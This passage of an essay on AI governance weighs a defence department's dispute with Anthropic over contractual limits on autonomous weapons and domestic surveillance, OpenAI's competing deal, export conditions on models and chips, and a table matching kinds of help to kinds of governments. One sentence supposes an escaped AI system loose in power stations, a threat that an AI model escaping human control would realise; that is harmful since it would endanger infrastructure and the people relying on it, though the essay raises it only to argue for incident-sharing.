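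The department argued that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a contractor should not add its own restrictions. This is a strong argument from democratic legitimacy, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. Officials also said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that they had no plans for it. They didn't want to find out during an attack that a supplier disapproved of how they were using its software.

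Anthropic replied that today's AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, so the limit would protect soldiers and civilians. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up. An American agency can buy data that people have shared with private companies, and AI can combine millions of these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Surveillance that most voters thought they had forbidden can therefore be lawful.

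The department's case seems better on weapons used against a foreign army, where an elected government has to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting. Anthropic's case seems better on surveillance, because the people who would carry it out also decide, at first, what the law allows, and they may do so in secret. A limit in a contract is a poor substitute for a law, but it can apply while Congress is still debating one.

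#### What the conditions achieved

A supplier's condition has little effect if the customer can get the same product elsewhere without it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It said the agreement also protected against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while allowing lawful uses. If OpenAI's limits are as strong in practice, the department had less reason to punish Anthropic for asking for them. If they are weaker, the department avoided Anthropic's limits by changing suppliers.

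Others doubt the limits for different reasons. Fudan University's centre for AI governance describes Anthropic's military red lines as a way of building a reputation for responsibility that also helps its market position. The Decoder reports that critics had pointed to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which helps American immigration authorities track migrants. A supplier that works through partners may not know where its help ends up, like the American officials whose aid reached paramilitaries in Colombia.

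A government can also set conditions on its suppliers. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that Amodei published his essay on the coalition on June 11. The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Lawfare later reported that the models were available again on July 1. Allies who had just read that they could share in the benefits of American AI had reason to question how long their access would last.

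Conditions on quantity are easier to enforce than conditions on purpose. A January 2026 American rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed some licensed chip sales to China, but capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker shipped to customers in the United States. Officials can check this from sales records. The rule also required buyers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, which is much harder to check from Washington.

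### Which help should go to whom?

The arguments are easier to apply if an adviser considers the type of help before considering which state would receive it. Some help mainly improves a government's judgement of dangers it shares with its rivals, some mainly speeds up its AI development, and some gives it more power over its own people. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and a badly designed project could change any of them.

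| Help | Judgement of shared danger | Speed of AI development | Power over a state's own people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Shared emergency protocols | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Full data on how AI speeds up research | Better | Faster | Little change |
| Advanced chips | Little change | Faster | Greater |
| AI for analysing citizens' data | Little change | Perhaps faster | Greater |
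| AI legal advice for citizens | Little change | Little change | Smaller |

An incident channel is worth offering to almost any government, including a harmful one. Even a selfish ruler doesn't want an escaped AI system in his own power stations, so he shares everyone else's interest in preventing it. In Aird and Shovelain's terms, the benevolence threshold for this kind of help is very low. The value-neutral position is strongest here, although an accurate forecast could still do harm if a government learned from it that a danger was smaller than it had feared.

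Help that speeds up development needs more caution, even when the recipient has good goals. It may give a careful leader more time or narrow the gap between two rivals, and the adviser often won't know which. Amodei's case for strengthening democracies is strongest when the extra lead is used for safety. A government that requests more chips could be asked in return to show how its companies will use the extra time.

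Tools for watching or controlling citizens need the strictest selection of recipients. Selling them can also strengthen the companies involved, as with facial recognition in China, so this help may speed up AI development too. Contractual limits may be useful in a democracy with working courts, but in a dictatorship they would depend on the goodwill of the government they are meant to restrain, so it would be safer to refuse. An adviser could also help people facing action by their government. Amodei proposes that they should all have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

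A general-purpose AI model is hard to place in the table because it can do all of these things. The same system that estimates the risk of an accident for a ministry can also write software for the secret police. A supplier could keep the model and sell only the estimates, so that it could refuse other work and stop selling if the government changed. A health ministry would probably accept those terms, but an army that wants every lawful use of the model probably wouldn't.
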